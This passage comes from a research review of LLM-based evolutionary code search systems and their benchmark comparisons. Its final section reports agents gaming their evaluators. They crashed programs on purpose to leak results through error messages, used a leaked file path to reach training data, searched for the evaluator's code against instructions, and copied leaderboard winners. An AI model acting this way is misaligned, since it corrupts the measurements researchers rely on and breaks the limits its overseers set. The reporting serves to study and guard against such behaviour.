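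Selection among noisy scores can explain most of the extra loss. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 points would take about 60 answers per question. With three answers, it is √20 times as large, or about 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds are equally good, the highest-scoring one will on average score about 2.25 standard deviations, or 5 points, above its true accuracy. Adding the 5 points that the hand-written scaffold lost gives a drop of about 10. Testing 500 candidates instead of 50 would make the error larger, because the highest score tends to rise as more candidates are tested.

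The remedy is to retest the best candidates more thoroughly. When the researchers did this with scaffolds, plain sampling found one about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

### CodeEvolve against OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

Developers have also compared full systems with one another. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source system with islands and a MAP-Elites archive. Most of its prompts show the model a strong parent program, the parent's recent ancestors and a few other programs for inspiration. For the remaining prompts, a second model first rewrites the instructions, and the system leaves out the ancestors so that the model writing the program is freer to try something new.

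The group ran CodeEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve three times each on nine mathematical problems, with the same budgets and open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. CodeEvolve had the best average on six problems. In packing 26 circles, for example, the averages were 2.636 for CodeEvolve, 2.550 for OpenEvolve and 2.476 for ShinkaEvolve. OpenEvolve had the best average on two problems and ShinkaEvolve on one, the first autocorrelation inequality.

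With only three runs, the results depend heavily on chance. For 32 circles, ShinkaEvolve averaged 2.532, but its best run reached 2.695. One system's developers ran the comparison, and the same settings may not suit all three systems equally well.

Assumpção and colleagues also ran CodeEvolve without evolution, giving every prompt only the original task and starting program, and it did worse than the full system on all the benchmarks. A simpler loop without the special prompts did better than no loop but needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system on 26 circles. For 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's 2.9379, by a small margin. In the comparison with the other frameworks, the full system averaged 2.9375 and its best run reached 2.9396.

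The choice of model can matter more than the evolutionary loop. In experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, plain sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro packed 26 circles with a total radius of 2.632. This beat the best of three runs of OpenEvolve (2.6245) or ShinkaEvolve (2.616) with Qwen3-Coder-30B, although the two studies used different prompts and budgets. CodeEvolve did better with the same Qwen model, passing AlphaEvolve's result on this problem after about 900 calls and $6. With Gemini 2.5 models, it took about 400 calls and $35.

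### Why the studies disagree

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that a loop with one parent competes with far more elaborate systems. Gideoni and colleagues found that sequential sampling, itself a simple loop, did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, and that it beat plain sampling on the mathematical problems and the Kaggle competitions. Both studies therefore support showing the model earlier programs, but neither gives much support to complicated rules for choosing them. They differ mainly on how well a model can do without any loop.

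The evidence is mixed on whether model strength explains the difference. The comparison between Qwen3-Coder-30B and Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this explanation, but the 2024 results do not, because GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were no better than small open models at plain sampling.

The kind of program probably matters as much. In the 2024 problems, the model writes a rule and the evaluator applies it as written, so if a constant is slightly off, only another model call can correct it. In the nine mathematical problems, a program may run for five minutes and search for good numbers itself, as many of AlphaEvolve's do. To pack 26 circles, it can start from random positions, let a standard optimiser adjust all 78 coordinates and radii, and repeat this thousands of times. This kind of search can replace many model calls, as it did when Pelleriti and colleagues tuned the constants of half-finished programs.

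The budgets also differ, since FunSearch needed more than a million calls to complete its 15-dimensional admissible set, whereas $20 pays for a few hundred to a couple of thousand programs. A search that small may end before its selection rule has much effect. Gideoni and colleagues think their results extend to larger budgets and cite later work on formal proofs, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. However, that pipeline was a simple loop, not plain sampling.

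The 2026 comparison includes only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, because running all the methods on one problem cost more than $70. With the plain prompt, ShinkaEvolve found the best circle packing in one run out of three, and at that rate a single run would probably miss it. Several of the wins and losses in the table could reverse in a second run. Robert Lange, one of ShinkaEvolve's developers, helped with its runs, so its results are less likely to be due to poor handling of the system.

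### An agent that runs its own experiments

In all these systems, the model writes a candidate without being able to run it. An agent can test an idea before submitting it, which changes the search operator as well as the loop around it. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) assigns an agent to each of three islands, and each agent keeps one conversation throughout the search. The agent edits a program, writes and runs analysis scripts, and submits a candidate to the evaluator when it chooses, with up to ten analyses before each submission. A MAP-Elites archive stores the results, and each agent can read any program in it, including those from other islands.

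To isolate the effect of the experiments, the group built an otherwise identical control version whose agent couldn't run analyses. They compared both versions with OpenEvolve on two tasks. One was online bin packing, scored by the share of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. The other was to write a rule for choosing which job a workshop machine should do next, scored by how late jobs finished compared with a published rule. The evaluator's test cases were hidden, but the task description included instructions for generating similar ones.

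The table gives the average score over five runs (lower is better), with the cost of model calls per run in brackets. The models were small, fast versions of DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen from 2026. Both agents submitted 90 programs per run, and OpenEvolve could submit up to 180.

| Task and model | Agent with experiments | Agent without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, DeepSeek | 3.42% ($1.08) | 5.54% ($0.42) | 5.74% ($3.06) |
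| Bin packing, GLM | 4.46% ($4.48) | 6.30% ($0.56) | 5.54% ($0.69) |
| Bin packing, Qwen | 3.70% ($3.69) | 5.98% ($0.34) | 6.13% ($1.10) |
| Workshop, DeepSeek | 0.840 ($0.60) | 0.970 ($0.10) | 0.911 ($1.84) |
| Workshop, GLM | 0.847 ($1.47) | 0.928 ($0.14) | 0.931 ($0.48) |
| Workshop, Qwen | 0.820 ($1.72) | 0.981 ($0.13) | 0.978 ($0.64) |

The agent with experiments did best in every row and kept its lead on new test cases. The agent without experiments did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve in any row, so the long conversation alone had no measurable benefit.

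One run shows what the experiments contributed. The agent started from best fit, as FunSearch did. It generated 400 sequences of items and found that 58% of the wasted space was in bins with fewer than 20 units left, too little for any item. It then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units left will eventually waste. Placing an item of size s changes the bin's expected waste from U(L) to U(L − s), so the new rule chooses the bin with the largest U(L) − U(L − s).

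Suppose an item of size 50 arrives and the open bins have 65 and 100 units left. Best fit chooses the fuller bin, leaving 15 units that no item can fill. The agent's program compares the expected waste, U, before and after each placement. Using the fuller bin raises U from 9.5 (at 65 units left) to 11.1 (at 15), while using the emptier bin keeps U at 9, so the program chooses the emptier bin. The agent submitted this program as its first candidate after ten analyses, and the excess fell from 6.55% to 5.39%. The rule that FunSearch evolved for this kind of problem had an excess of 6.10% on the same test cases.

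The agent's average score reached OpenEvolve's final level after only 3 to 26 official evaluations. This count excludes the agent's own simulations, which gave it much of the feedback it would otherwise have needed from the evaluator. These simulations were quick because a script could imitate the hidden test in under a minute. An agent can't rely on such simulations if each test needs hours on special hardware.

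Running experiments made the agent cost 2.6 to 13 times as much as its control. At equal cost, the agent still did better on bin packing with every model, but on the workshop task the control was ahead at first because it made inexpensive improvements while the other agent was still analysing. Peng and colleagues did not test whether the control would catch up if it spent the same total amount. The agent cost more than OpenEvolve with two of the models but less with DeepSeek, which wrote 15,000 to 27,000 tokens per request when it had to reason without running anything.

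A different task gave a similar result. The programs had to recover the equations behind twelve sets of scientific data, and the agent with experiments could analyse the training data directly. It recovered 11 equations, exactly or with negligible extra terms, for $6.54 in total, while the control recovered 6 for $12.12. One equation contained a wave whose frequency the evaluator's fitting routine could not find. The agent scanned possible frequencies in a script, and two of its three islands submitted the right equation on their first attempt. The control had to guess frequencies one submission at a time and submitted the right equation on its 107th attempt. Each method ran only once per equation, so the totals are rough.

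It is less clear whether an agent still needs the population. Agents read another island's program before 215 submissions. Of these, 169 improved the best score on the agent's own island, but only 29 improved the best score of the whole run. Every run allowed exchange between islands, so the researchers could not tell how much it contributed.

### Prescribing a scientific method

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) tested whether an agent searches better if it has to reason like a scientist. Before each change, the agent, built on GLM-4.7, had to write down a hypothesis and predict the score. After the test, it had to explain any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stalled, a second agent proposed a new way of looking at the problem. The task was to find the DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. The score is the chance that a program's pattern ranks a real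 binding site above a decoy, so guessing gives 0.5.

The search produced a program called DALE, which averaged 0.842 on 132 proteins. STREME, a standard tool, averaged 0.803 and took 11 times as long. Smith then registered a plan to test which parts of the procedure mattered, and ran ten versions of the loop ten times each, with 15 iterations per run. For comparison, Smith started about 200 independent agents from the same prompts and calculated the expected best score among 15 of them. Each agent used about a million tokens, so this baseline is much stronger than 15 single replies from a model.

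Fifteen independent agents would reach 0.846 on average. The loop with the full scientific procedure reached only 0.794, using seven to eight times as many tokens. A loop without the procedure reached 0.846, the same as the independent agents. Only one version clearly beat both pools of independent agents. It reached 0.890 with a prompt that contained just the problem, the testing interface, a baseline and the last attempt.

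The agents were also poor at predicting scores. Depending on the version, 32% to 61% of the scores fell within the range the agent had predicted, and most of the others were worse than predicted. The predictions did not become more accurate during a run.

The minimal loop's lead did not carry over to new data. The scores above come from the 15 test cases that guided the search. On 53 other proteins, the best program from the minimal loop scored 0.874, the best from the full procedure 0.877, and the best from an independent agent 0.876. These "best" programs are the ones, among hundreds, that scored highest on the new proteins, so their scores don't show what a user would get by choosing a program on its original score. In one run of another version, the score on the new proteins rose to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while the agent continued to optimise for the 15 cases.

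Smith concludes that automated research amounts to sampling, selecting and recombining what models learned in training. That is a broad claim to base on one model and one task. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that a prescribed reasoning procedure can use up tokens without improving the programs.

This is compatible with the results of Peng and colleagues. In their control, the agent lost the ability to run its own code between submissions. In Smith's experiment, all the versions could run code, and most of the changes concerned what the agent had to write down. Running code gives the agent new information, whereas a worksheet only rearranges what is already in its context. Peng and colleagues cite a similar finding from SR-Scientist, an earlier system for discovering equations. Without its data analysis tool, the share of problems it solved fell from 63.6% to 35.7% with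 one model, though less with two others.

### Agents that look for the evaluator

An operator that can run code can also look for the hidden tests. AgenticEvolve's programs and scripts ran as ordinary processes under rules about which files they could use, but the operating system did not enforce those rules. Peng and colleagues therefore checked the recorded code, outputs and reasoning of every run for forbidden access.

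In the bin-packing and workshop runs, the error messages from 120 of 131 failed evaluations revealed where the evaluator's files were. No program used this information. Three analysis scripts tried to reconstruct the hidden test cases, for instance by trying many random seeds, and all three failed. One run reported success, but only 1.1% of its items matched the real ones, about what chance would give.

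The control agent was not supposed to run experiments, but it found a way to do so. In one run, it submitted a program that simulated about 150 packing rules while loading, then deliberately crashed to return the rankings in the error message. The program used self-generated data and did not expose the hidden tests, but it weakened the distinction the comparison was meant to measure.

A more serious case occurred in the equation task. A crash revealed a file path, and later programs from the control agent used it to reach the training data, fitted equations to them and passed the answers back through error messages. The frequency they found then spread to the other islands. Peng and colleagues discarded the control runs and repeated them with the feedback from a crash reduced to one line. Agents in the new runs still tried to extract information through printed text and error messages, but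 failed. In an agent run with experiments, a script searched the computer for the evaluator's source code, despite instructions to stay in its own directory.

Smith had a similar leak. Two agents that were supposed to work independently read the study's leaderboard and submitted copies of an earlier winning program. Smith deleted all 36 runs from that period because the copies would have made plain sampling look better than it was.
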